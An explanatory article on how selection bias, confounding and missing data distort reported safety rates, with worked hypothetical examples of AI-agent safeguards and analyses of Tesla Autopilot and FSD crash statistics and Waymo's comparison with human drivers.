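# Selection Bias in Reported Safety Results for AI Systems

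## What a reported safety effect compares

Selection bias in reported safety results is an error in the estimated safety of an AI system, or in the estimated effect of a safety measure, that arises when something other than chance determines which cases are compared. Safety results are usually rates, such as crashes per million miles for an automated car, missed tumours per thousand scans, or harmful actions per thousand tasks for an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools). A developer or researcher then compares the rate with another, such as the rate for human drivers or for tasks done without the safety measure. If one group of cases was harder, the difference between the rates reflects difficulty as well as safety.

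*Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) describes an early case of this problem, a dispute at the Statistical Society of London in the winter of 1843–44. Chadwick had compared districts by their average age at death. The actuary Neison objected that no two districts had the same mix of ages, so the averages did not measure life expectancy.

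A safeguard (any measure intended to reduce harm from an AI system) can look effective for the same reason even if it does nothing. Suppose a company turns on a useless safeguard for some of an agent's tasks and leaves it off for others. With or without it, easy tasks cause 1 incident per 1,000 tasks and hard tasks cause 10. Staff mostly turn it on for routine work, so 90% of the guarded tasks are easy, compared with 30% of the unguarded ones.

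| Hypothetical tasks | Easy tasks | Incidents on easy tasks | Hard tasks | Incidents on hard tasks | Overall rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 90,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.9 |
| Unguarded | 30,000 | 30 | 70,000 | 700 | 7.3 |

Dividing 1.9 by 7.3 gives 0.26, and the company could announce that its safeguard cuts incidents by 74%.

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened, measured in this example by the number of tasks (for cars it would be miles). Strata are groups of cases alike in a risk factor, such as the easy and hard tasks here. The rate ratio of 0.26 is the incident rate in one group divided by the rate in the comparison group. Allocation is the process that determines which cases get the safeguard. In this example, staff habitually switched it on for routine work, which accounts for the whole apparent 74% reduction.

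The company wants to know the causal effect, which is the difference between what happens to a set of cases with the safeguard and what would happen to the same cases without it. If the safeguard were on for all 200,000 tasks, there would be 920 incidents, 120 from easy tasks and 800 from hard ones. If it were off for all of them, there would also be 920, so the causal effect is zero.

In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2020) define a causal effect as a comparison of the same population under two treatments, and an association as a comparison of two separate parts of that population. In their invented example of 20 heart patients, 10 would die if all received a transplant and 10 would die if none did, so the transplant has no average effect. Yet 7 of the 13 patients who received a transplant died, compared with 3 of the 7 who did not, as would be expected if surgeons gave the hearts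 to sicker patients. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a transplant, so the outcome under the other treatment has to be estimated from other patients.

Testers of language models can get closer to a same-case comparison because they can ask a model the same question several times, which seldom happens in ordinary use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models on the same four safety test sets, both directly and through three scaffolds, which are software wrapped around the model. Every configuration used the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain any difference between configurations. Two of the three scaffolds had limited effects on the pooled results.

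The two halves of the comparison must also differ only in the safeguard. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), an evaluation of safeguards for biology assistants, describes a real case close to the useless safeguard above. Two setups passed the evaluation's test for selective blocking, but when the researchers separated the layers, they credited 55.3 points to the model provider's own blocking, and −4.3 and 0.0 points to the controllers added on top.

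### Splitting the difference in two

A short formula separates the effect of the safeguard from the effect of the mix of tasks. Write R₁ for the overall incident rate in guarded work and R₀ for the rate in unguarded work. For each stratum k, let p be its share of exposure and r its incident rate, with the same subscripts 1 and 0. Each overall rate is then a weighted average: R₁ = Σ p₁ₖr₁ₖ and R₀ = Σ p₀ₖr₀ₖ. Adding and subtracting Σ p₁ₖr₀ₖ, which is the rate the guarded mix of tasks would have had without the safeguard, gives

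R₁ − R₀ = Σ p₁ₖ(r₁ₖ − r₀ₖ) + Σ (p₁ₖ − p₀ₖ)r₀ₖ

The first sum compares guarded with unguarded tasks within each stratum and weights the differences by the guarded mix. The second sum holds the incident rates at their unguarded values and changes only the mix. For the useless safeguard, the first sum is 0.9 × (1 − 1) + 0.1 × (10 − 10) = 0. The second sum is (0.9 − 0.3) × 1 + (0.1 − 0.7) × 10 = −5.4 per 1,000, which is the entire gap between 1.9 and 7.3.

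Demographers have long used splits of this kind on death rates, following a 1955 paper by Kitagawa. Her own version, as Keiding and Clayton set it out, treats the two groups symmetrically and weights by the average of their mixes. The choice matters once a safeguard does something. Suppose a different hypothetical safeguard halves incidents on hard tasks, from 10 to 5 per 1,000, and leaves easy tasks alone, with the same allocation as before. The overall gap is now 1.4 − 7.3 = −5.9, and three defensible weightings divide it in three ways:

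| Mix used to weight the within-stratum differences (hypothetical) | Due to the safeguard, per 1,000 | Due to the mix, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded work | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Average of the two | −2.0 | −3.9 |
| Unguarded work | −3.5 | −2.4 |

*Group-Level Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes this dependence on the reference group as a known limit of two-term splits. Knowing about it is useful in safety work. The −0.5 figure estimates what the safeguard achieved on the tasks that had it, and the −3.5 figure estimates what it would achieve on the tasks that did not. A company deciding whether to extend the safeguard to those other tasks needs the second estimate.

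Either figure is a causal effect only if guarded and unguarded tasks in the same stratum are alike in everything else that affects harm. Keiding and Clayton describe a case from 1882 in which the groups being compared were not alike. The Danish statistician Westergaard compared the number of deaths among doctors between 1815 and 1870 with the number expected from the mortality of men of the same ages. Using national rates, he expected 301 deaths, but there were 341, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. Using separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, he expected 392, so the same doctors looked healthy. Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division stopped changing the answer. That is a good habit, but neither it nor, according to Hernán and Robins, any test can prove that the groups are alike in factors nobody recorded.

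### Confounding by difficulty

Confounding, selective observation of outcomes, and lack of overlap can each make a reported safety effect unreliable. They require different remedies, and correcting for one may not fix the others.

The useless safeguard appeared to reduce incidents because of confounding, in which a factor (here, difficulty) affects both the allocation and the chance of harm. With only two strata, the second term of the formula reduces to the gap in the share of hard tasks (10% minus 70%, or −0.6) times the gap in incident rates between hard and easy tasks (10 minus 1, or 9 per 1,000), which equals −5.4 per 1,000. Both links are necessary, because the product would be zero if staff had allocated the safeguard without regard to difficulty or if hard tasks caused no more incidents than easy ones. In a medical example from Hernán and Robins, surgeons match donated hearts to patients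 partly by certain genes, but those genes do not predict death, so the matching does not distort the comparison and needs no correction.

The product can also have the opposite sign. In another of their examples, aspirin halves deaths, yet patients who take it die 1.5 times as often as those who don't, because doctors prescribe it to people at high risk. Swapping the two task mixes in the hypothetical example makes the useless safeguard appear to multiply incidents by 3.8.

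If the company recorded difficulty, it can compare guarded and unguarded tasks of the same difficulty, or standardise, which means recalculating the rates as if both groups had the same mix of easy and hard tasks. Counting each guarded easy task as a third of a task (0.3/0.9) and each guarded hard task as seven (0.7/0.1) brings the guarded rate to 7.3, the same as the unguarded rate. If the company did not record difficulty, assigning the safeguard to future tasks at random would make its use independent of difficulty.

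Simpson's paradox is confounding strong enough to reverse the result. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) traces it to an overlooked confounder that is unevenly distributed between the groups. Suppose a hypothetical safeguard raises incidents from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 on easy tasks and from 10 to 12 on hard ones. Under the original allocation, the overall rate is 2.55 per 1,000 with the safeguard and 7.3 without it, an apparent cut of 65%. In the formula, the first term is +0.65 and the second is still −5.4. The result reverses whenever the second term has the opposite sign to the first and is larger in magnitude.

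The best-known example of Simpson's paradox concerns graduate admissions at Berkeley. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* gives a stylised version in which a university admits 84% of men and 78% of women, although each of its two faculties admits a larger share of women than men. One faculty admits 97% of women and 91% of men, and the other admits 33% of women and 20% of men. Men have the higher overall rate because 90% of them apply to the faculty that admits nearly everyone, compared with 70% of women.

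Keiding and Clayton point out that Simpson himself warned, in his 1951 paper, against assuming that the finer breakdown is always the right one. He interpreted one table of numbers in two ways. In the first, the table recorded medical treatment, survival and sex, and the right answer came from looking at men and women separately. In the second, it recorded the colour of playing cards, whether they were court cards, and how dirty a baby had made them. There the right answer came from ignoring dirt, because dirt was a result of the other two. Strata used to evaluate a safeguard should therefore describe tasks as they stood before it acted. If the safeguard works by stopping actions, sorting tasks by how many actions the agent took would be a mistake.

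### Outcomes that go unobserved

Selective observation can produce a false effect even when the guarded and unguarded tasks are equally hard. Suppose a company assigns a useless safeguard by coin toss to 10,000 of 20,000 tasks, and 50 incidents occur in each half. The safeguard's software tends to lose the log when a task goes wrong, and an analyst discards every task with an incomplete log, which removes 30 of the guarded incidents. The analyst then finds 2.0 incidents per 1,000 guarded tasks and 5.0 per 1,000 unguarded tasks, so the safeguard seems to prevent 60% of incidents.

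Sorting tasks by difficulty would not fix this, because a task's outcome determines whether it stays in the data. The company can instead recover the missing outcomes, or weight the remaining cases if it knows how likely each kind of case was to stay in the data. If it can do neither, it can report a range. If all 30 discarded tasks could have been incidents, the true guarded rate is between 2.0 and 5.0 per 1,000. A rate of 5.0 would mean no effect.

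Measurements of AI agents can be biased in the same way. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) models the effect of choosing which tasks to run repeatedly. An estimate that should be 1 converges to 1.14 in the model if harder, longer tasks get more repeat runs, and to 1.73 if easier, shorter tasks do. Dropping the tasks that all other models solve, or that none of them solve, generally biases the estimate as well. Public incident records also overrepresent severe cases from large organisations in rich Western countries, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026).

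Epidemiologists often use "selection bias" only for this problem. In *A structural approach to selection bias*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) define it as restricting or adjusting the analysis by something that both the treatment side and the outcome side influence, such as having a complete log. Machine-learning researchers use the term differently. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe one basic form as a difference in the mix of inputs while the outcome for any given input stays the same. The formula's second term then accounts for the whole gap. The wider sense of selection bias, which is any error from a non-random choice of cases, covers both of these uses and confounding.

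### Strata with no comparison

Overlap requires every stratum of interest to contain cases both with and without the safeguard. A company that requires human approval for every irreversible action has no unguarded irreversible actions, so r₀ₖ does not exist for that stratum and neither term of the formula has a value. Hernán and Robins make the same point with the example of doctors who give a transplant to every patient in critical condition, which leaves no data on how such patients fare without one.

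Analysts can see this problem as an empty cell in a table, whereas an unrecorded confounder doesn't appear in the data. They can limit the claim to strata that include cases both with and without the safeguard. They can also extrapolate from neighbouring strata, such as from reversible actions to irreversible ones, but the estimate then depends on an assumption about how the strata resemble each other. To estimate the effect on irreversible actions without that assumption, somebody has to leave the safeguard off for a few of them, perhaps in a simulated environment where they cannot cause real damage.

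### Why more data does not remove the bias

A confidence interval describes how much an estimate would vary by chance if one repeated the same data collection. Collecting more tasks under the same allocation shrinks that variation. It does nothing to the −5.4, which comes from the allocation and would still be there with infinitely many tasks. Hernán and Robins define systematic bias in just these terms, as an effect that the data cannot identify at any sample size. Approximate intervals for the useless safeguard, with incident counts at their expected values, show the consequence:

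| Tasks in each group (hypothetical) | Incidents, guarded and unguarded | Apparent effect per 1,000 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9 and 7.3 | −5.4 | −11.3 to 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 19 and 73 | −5.4 | −7.3 to −3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,900 and 7,300 | −5.4 | −5.6 to −5.2 |

The true effect is zero, but only the smallest study has an interval that includes zero, because the larger studies estimate the wrong quantity more precisely.

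Recording which tasks were easy and which were hard would help. The company with 10,000 tasks in each group could then calculate the first term of the formula separately. Its estimate would be 0, with an interval of roughly −1.3 to 1.3 per 1,000. This interval is about seven times as wide as the one from a million tasks without difficulty labels, but it contains the true effect.

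## Driver assistance used mainly on freeways

In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly crash rates that pooled easy and hard miles, much as the hypothetical company pooled easy and hard tasks. Its Autopilot system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over, which engineers call Level 2 automation. Drivers decide when to turn it on, and in those years they did so mostly on freeways, where cars crash less often per mile than on other roads. With Autopilot off, most Teslas still had active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and Tesla reported miles driven with only these features as a separate category.

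Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined Tesla's eleven reports from the third quarter of 2018 to the first quarter of 2021. On average, the crash rate on Autopilot was 43% below the rate with active safety features only. After he adjusted for road type, the average difference was 10%. Both figures describe that period, and Tesla has since changed its software, cars and reports.

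Tesla published only the average distance between crashes in each category, without crash counts, total mileage or a breakdown by road type. The disputed 2017 finding on Tesla's Autosteer also involved missing mileage data.

### Standardising one quarter

Goodall used direct standardisation, which replaces each group's overall crash rate with Σ wₖrₖ, where rₖ is the group's own crash rate in stratum k and wₖ is that stratum's share of miles in the standard mix. Westergaard calculated expected deaths among Danish doctors by indirect standardisation, which applies outside rates to the group's own mix. The direct method needs a crash rate for each road type, so Goodall had to infer those rates from other studies.

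A study of cars around Boston put 93% of Autopilot miles on freeways, compared with 30% of miles with active safety features only. The crash ratio came from SHRP 2, an American project that recorded people's everyday driving with cameras and sensors. Its drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them. If p is the share of miles on freeways, k is the 2.01 ratio and f is the unknown freeway crash rate, then the published rate R must satisfy

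R = f[p + k(1 − p)]

In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figure for Autopilot was equivalent to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. Dividing this by 0.93 + 2.01 × 0.07 = 1.071 gives a freeway rate of 22.3, and multiplying that by 2.01 gives a non-freeway rate of 44.9. The rate with active safety features only was 48.8. Dividing it by 0.30 + 2.01 × 0.70 = 1.707 gives 28.6 on freeways and, after multiplying by 2.01, 57.5 elsewhere. Goodall then weighted both pairs of rates by the SHRP 2 mix, with 28% of miles on freeways and 72% on other roads.

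| First quarter of 2021, crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot | Active safety features only |
|---|---|---|
| Published rate | 23.9 | 48.8 |
| Share of miles on freeways | 93% | 30% |
| Inferred freeway rate | 22.3 | 28.6 |
| Inferred non-freeway rate | 44.9 | 57.5 |
| Rate standardised to 28% freeway driving | 38.6 | 49.5 |

The apparent reduction for that quarter falls from 51% to 22%. The formula that split the useless safeguard's result in two also splits the 24.9-point gap between these rates into 18.2 points from the mix of roads and 6.7 points from lower crash rates on the same type of road.

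The choice of 28% affects both adjusted rates but not their ratio, which is the published ratio multiplied by 1.707/1.071, or about 1.6. Goodall used the same freeway shares and crash ratio throughout, so this multiplier is the same for every quarter. Autopilot therefore loses its advantage in any quarter when its published rate was more than about 63% of the other rate. In 2019, the adjusted Autopilot rate was higher in the second quarter (49.4 against 46.3) and the fourth (52.6 against 48.3).

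Autopilot's adjusted rate averaged 2% below the comparison rate in 2018 and 2019, and 19% below it from the start of 2020. The system may have improved, but the adjustment uses freeway shares from early 2018. If drivers later changed where they used Autopilot, that would appear as a change in safety.

### How firm the inputs are

The freeway shares came from an unpublished MIT study of 323,384 miles driven by 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. The MIT researchers sorted the miles by speed limit. Goodall counted every road with a limit of 55 mph or more as a freeway, although some of these roads have junctions and traffic lights.

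He checked the result against studies of similar systems. Cadillac drivers drove 99% of their miles on freeways when using Super Cruise, General Motors' counterpart to Autopilot. For Range Rover and Volvo drivers, the freeway share of assisted miles was between 81% and 93%. Using 81% in the formula instead of 93% makes the average Autopilot reduction 19%, and using 99% makes it 4%. An error of that size in the freeway share would change the estimate, but it would still be a reduction.

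The 2.01 ratio is a weaker input because it depends on what counts as a crash. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. Goodall matched these with the two most serious SHRP 2 crash classes, which include crashes with as little as $1,500 of damage. SHRP 2 drivers had 668 such crashes per 100 million miles, about 14 times the rate Tesla reported for its cars with active safety features in early 2021. They had 27 crashes per 100 million miles in which an airbag deployed, much closer to Tesla's figures.

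Airbag crashes in SHRP 2 were slightly more frequent on freeways, at 29 per 100 million miles compared with 26 elsewhere. Using that ratio would eliminate the correction for road type. However, the study covered only about 35 million miles after weighting for age, so the airbag rates are based on roughly nine crashes, far too few to estimate a ratio.

Better evidence now comes from Tesla's *Article 39*, a data set the company assembled to win European approval for a newer system. It gives collisions by road type for January to October 2025. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 3.5 times as many airbag or restraint deployments per mile off highways as on them. The next table applies each candidate ratio to Goodall's eleven quarters and keeps his other inputs unchanged.

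| Source of the ratio | Non-freeway rate divided by freeway rate | Average Autopilot rate compared with active safety features only |
|---|---|---|
| SHRP 2, airbag crashes | 0.90 | 47% lower |
| SHRP 2, severe crashes | 1.83 | 15% lower |
| SHRP 2, severe and police-reportable crashes (Goodall's choice) | 2.01 | 10% lower |
| Tesla's manually driven cars, 2025 | 3.5 | 34% higher |

Autopilot's average advantage disappears at a ratio of about 2.3, not far above the one Goodall used. The 2025 ratio may not suit the older reports. It counts only limited-access roads as highways, and it is based on the highway miles that people still drove manually after using automation for many others. Tesla's manual drivers also drove 46% of their miles on highways in 2025, rather than 30%. Using that share with the higher ratio puts Autopilot 14% above the comparison rate instead of 34%.

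An earlier correction by the writer Brad Templeton used fatality rates. Goodall thought these probably overstated the risk of crashing on freeways, because higher speeds make crashes deadlier. The two disagreed about which ratio to use, but both found that adjusting for road type removed much of the reported benefit. The adjustment could plausibly remove all of the benefit, and the old reports are not enough to tell whether Autopilot was a little safer or a little less safe than manual driving on the same kind of road.

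### Differences within a road type

The adjustment treats all freeway miles as equally risky. Goodall lists several reasons to doubt this. Some driver-assistance features do not work in rain or snow, so drivers use them disproportionately in clear weather. Drivers also often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, and both manoeuvres carry extra risk. Tesla counted a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system had been on within the previous five seconds, which includes some of the crashes just after a handover. Even so, steady driving within a lane may have made up a larger share of Autopilot miles than of manual miles.

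These factors would all make Autopilot look safer than it is. Congestion could bias the comparison either way, depending on whether drivers used the system more in heavy traffic or on empty roads. A sensitivity analysis can estimate how strong such unrecorded factors would have to be to account for the 43% figure.

Driver age matters mainly when the comparison is with the general public. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, 47.5% were between 55 and 74, compared with 27% of licensed American drivers, and hardly any were under 25. Goodall reweighted the owners to match the national mix of ages, using SHRP 2 crash rates for each age group, and Tesla's crash rates rose by about 11%. He used the same owner ages for driving with and without Autopilot, so both rates rose by the same proportion and the ratio between them did not change. If older owners used Autopilot more than younger ones did, age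 would distort that ratio too, but Tesla's reports contained no information about the drivers.

### The revised reports

Repeating the calculation with Tesla's revised figures gives a different answer. In *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, Goodall (2023) traced a change that Tesla made to its past reports in January 2023. The company said it had found double-counted events, invalid mileage records and events in which no restraint had deployed. Its corrections lowered the Autopilot crash rates by 3.6% on average.

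Tesla also merged all driving without Autopilot into one category. The merged rate should have been close to the old rate with active safety features, because drivers seldom turn those features off. When researchers checked cars of various makes at service departments in 2016, 93% of 659 front-crash prevention systems were on. Yet the merged rate followed the old rate for driving without the features. For the first quarter of 2021, the comparison rate rose from 48.8 to 101.6 crashes per 100 million miles, and Autopilot's apparent reduction in crashes grew from 51% to 79%. Goodall considered missing data and an unusual definition of when the features count as active as possible explanations, but could not determine the cause.

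The change affects the best-known reply to his first paper. In *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*, Lennox, Scully and colleagues (2024) at the consultancy Exponent applied his method to the revised figures. They converted the non-Autopilot rate to an estimate for highways alone and found that Autopilot's rate was lower in every quarter. Using regression, they estimated the gap at about 8 crashes per 100 million miles from a starting level of about 40, and found that it widened over time. The result is statistically significant, but if the merged category consists largely of miles without active safety features, the gap includes the benefit of emergency braking as well as that of Autopilot.

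Tesla kept publishing pooled Autopilot figures for years. The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023) reported 0.18 accidents per million miles for Autopilot, on what Tesla called mostly highway miles, compared with a US average of 1.53 for all roads. Electrek (2025) was still objecting to this mismatch in road types when Tesla released its report for the second quarter of 2025. For the third quarter, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*, Tesla claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 without it. Road type alone is unlikely to explain this gap. Even with the 2025 crash ratio and the Boston freeway shares, correcting for road type multiplies Autopilot's relative crash rate by about 2.4, which leaves it more than 60% lower. The comparison group, which is unexplained, could account for part of the remaining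 difference.

### Tesla's current report on supervised driving

Tesla's newer safety report covers Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also handles city streets but requires a driver to supervise. The report keeps the five-second rule but separates highway from non-highway driving, which fixes the largest defect of the old series. Tesla calls a collision "major" if it deploys an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset, and "minor" if it deploys none of these but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.

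Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives the figures from the October 2026 edition, which covers the previous twelve months in North America:

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 6,006,200 |
| Manual, with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| Manual, without active safety features (cars from before 2014) | 845,915 |
| Tesla's estimate of the US average | 660,164 |

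Tesla's headline claim is that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than the US average. That factor is the product of two others. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features go 3.1 times as far between major collisions as the estimated average vehicle, and Teslas on FSD go 3.0 times as far as those manually driven Teslas. Only the second factor compares driving with FSD to driving a Tesla manually.

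The US average is also a rough estimate. Tesla divides federal mileage figures by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critique of the November 2025 edition, points out that a vehicle can need towing even if no airbag deployed. The benchmark therefore includes crashes that Tesla would leave out of its own count. The federal sources also lack a matching split by road type, so Tesla uses the split from its manually driven fleet, which makes its highway and non-highway benchmarks for the average American vehicle depend on how Tesla owners crash.

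Tesla acknowledges that these assumptions may raise or lower the average, and that many crashes are never reported to the police. It argues that the comparison with manually driven Teslas is the most direct, because the cars belong to one fleet and record collisions in the same way, and that the US average only reinforces it. Tesla is right that the comparison within its own fleet is the most direct, and this is a good reason to set the nine-fold claim aside.

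### Standardising the newer data

The European submission contains what Goodall lacked, which is collisions and miles for both kinds of driving on each class of road. Direct standardisation then needs no borrowed ratio. These are the major collisions in North America from January to October 2025, with manual driving limited to cars with active safety features:

| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD, per 100 million miles | Manual, per 100 million miles | Rate ratio |
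|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63.1% | 45.7% | 11.8 | 21.3 | 0.55 |
| Arterial | 10.5% | 10.0% | 14.4 | 45.9 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 22.1% | 33.0% | 38.3 | 76.0 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 4.3% | 11.3% | 59.7 | 99.9 | 0.60 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 20.0 | 50.7 | 0.39 |

Arterials carry through traffic, urban collectors link parts of a town, and local access roads serve particular addresses. Across all roads, the FSD rate is 61% lower than the manual rate. If FSD had kept its own rate on each type of road but driven the same mix of roads as manual drivers, it would have had 0.457 × 11.8 + 0.100 × 14.4 + 0.330 × 38.3 + 0.113 × 59.7, or about 26.2 major collisions per 100 million miles, 48% below the manual rate of 50.7. The mix of roads accounts for a little over a third of the gap, compared with nearly three-quarters in Goodall's figures for early 2021.

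According to EVwire, Tesla's FSD cars had 12 collisions in 102.1 million km in Europe, which Tesla presents as 4.1 times safer than manual driving. Highways made up 64% of the FSD distance and 45% of the manual distance. The same correction, which standardises FSD to the manual mix of roads, lowers the factor to about 3.1. The approximate 95% interval, which accounts only for chance, is wide (1.7 to 5.6) because there were so few collisions.

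A changing mix of roads can also make a system look worse than it is. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter, reports that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% in the November 2025 report to 42% in the October 2026 report. If the collision rate on each type of road stayed at its 2025 level, that shift alone would raise the overall FSD rate by about 7%.

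### What road type leaves out

The remaining difference of roughly half is much larger than any difference left after Goodall's adjustment, and independent analysts still distrust it. Koopman argues that drivers use FSD on easier miles within each road class. For example, FSD reportedly switches off in sun glare, which would leave some dangerous driving to humans. People who pay for FSD may also be more careful drivers, or may live where the roads are better. He adds that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them, and that Tesla's public report does not define "highway" clearly enough to rule out a comparison of interstates with more dangerous rural highways.

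The European submission partly addresses the last point by defining highways as limited-access roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. But its FSD figures cover only cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, and Tesla describes no such restriction for the manually driven cars. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between the cars.

Koopman concludes that the November report supports no useful conclusion about FSD's safety in practice, and that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous. That seems too strong for the 2025 data by road class, in which FSD has the lower collision rate on all four classes and hidden selection would have to halve the rate to explain the difference. Goodall is sceptical for a different reason. The Verge Today's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading* quotes him as saying that FSD appears on the surface to perform fairly well,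 but that he has "very little faith" in the numbers because of what he calls Tesla's past deceptions. More detailed strata would not answer that objection, because outsiders cannot check the collision counts.

On its public safety page, Tesla calls the improvement "clear and undeniable". It is more careful in its material for regulators, where it states that it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the driving situation, that these may influence when drivers choose FSD, and that the results are associations rather than causal estimates. As a partial remedy, Tesla offers tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with results separated by weather and time of day. FSD passed more than 99% of over 230,000 scenarios, but a pass rate does not show how often people driving the same routes in the same conditions would have crashed.

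## Choosing a human comparison for robotaxis

Tesla's drivers choose when to turn its systems on. In a robotaxi, the automation drives every mile, and the company decides where and when the cars run. This removes the driver's choice as a source of selection, but it also leaves no ordinary manual driving by the same fleet to compare with. Researchers therefore have to take the human crash rate, or benchmark, from other people's driving and decide which people, roads and hours to include.

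Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage. Its cars are Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without supervision within an operational design domain, the roads, places and conditions the company designed them for.

### The insurance institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. The researchers started with the crash reports that operators had to send to the federal road safety agency between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, occurred while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. They also excluded two with incomplete narratives,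 which left 736.

Many of the 736 incidents were too slight for an ordinary driver to report. Police records of human crashes leave such incidents out, so the researchers read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, disregarding the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. They judged 80 incidents reportable, 79 possibly reportable and 577 not reportable.

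The researchers counted uncertain cases as crashes, which makes the automated cars look less safe. Of the 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation, which had covered about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (rate ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). The largest gap was in rear-ending another vehicle, where Waymo's rate was 91% lower. Its rate was 85% lower for single-vehicle crashes and 61% lower for side-impact and angle crashes.

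These results depend on a subjective judgement about each narrative. If only the definite cases count, Waymo has 25 crashes and its rate is 88% below the human rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar written rule to the federal reports. The model rated 26.8% of incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for the IIHS team. Increasing Waymo's count in the same proportion gives about 79 crashes and a rate 61% below the human rate. Waymo would match the human rate if about 139 of the 308 driverless incidents that the IIHS team rejected were reportable. Across all operators, only 16% of the rejected incidents had any police involvement on file.

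Teoh and colleagues left interstates and freeways out of the figures for human drivers because driverless Waymo cars did not use them in those years. About 22% of human drivers' crashes happened on these roads. Including these lower-risk roads would have lowered the human crash rate and made Waymo look worse than it was, the reverse of the bias in Tesla's early reports.

### Testing the mix of cities

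Waymo and human drivers also split their miles differently between cities. Phoenix and San Francisco accounted for 89% of Waymo's miles but 55% of the human ones, while Los Angeles accounted for 10% of Waymo's and 41% of the human ones. Indirect standardisation, which Westergaard used for Danish doctors, can test whether this affects the comparison. It divides Waymo's observed crashes by the number expected if Waymo had crashed at the human rate in each city.

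The expected counts below come from multiplying the preprint's human crash rate for each city by Waymo's mileage there. The counts themselves do not appear in the preprint.

| City | Waymo miles, millions | Waymo crashes | Human rate per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Observed divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 4.63 | 130.7 | 0.24 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 2.40 | 38.4 | 0.65 |
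| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 4.01 | 20.7 | 0.29 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.48 | 1.9 | 1.04 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 4.06 | 191.8 | 0.33 |

Matching by city gives about 192 expected crashes against 64 observed, a reduction of 67% instead of 68%. The correction is small because Waymo drove disproportionately in both the city with the highest human crash rate and the city with the lowest, and the two effects nearly cancel. Matching by year as well raises the expected number to about 206 and the reduction to 69%, but it relies more heavily on the 2024 mileage estimates for Phoenix and San Francisco. Those estimates changed so sharply from the year before that Teoh and colleagues suspected a data error or a change in state reporting.

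Direct standardisation, which Goodall used for Autopilot, gives 68%. It would be a poor choice here because it needs a reliable Waymo rate in every city. Austin has 4% of the human miles, but its two Waymo crashes would contribute 12% of the standardised rate. The indirect method adds up Waymo's crashes across cities and takes the city rates from human data, which has thousands of crashes in every city.

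The results varied widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher in the preprint and 4% higher in the press release, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), but the Austin result is based on two crashes and could easily be chance. Phoenix accounts for two-thirds of the expected crashes. Without it, Waymo had 33 crashes where 61 were expected, a 46% reduction. Arizona also requires drivers to report crashes with as little as $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the Phoenix benchmark may include more minor crashes.

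### Speed limits, darkness and empty cars

Standardising by city requires mileage for each city. For several other factors, Teoh and colleagues knew where the crashes had happened but had no matching mileage.

Speed is one of these factors. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 48% were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, or 10% if those with no recorded limit are left out. Roads with limits above 45 mph had 20% of the human crashes and none of Waymo's, even with freeways excluded.

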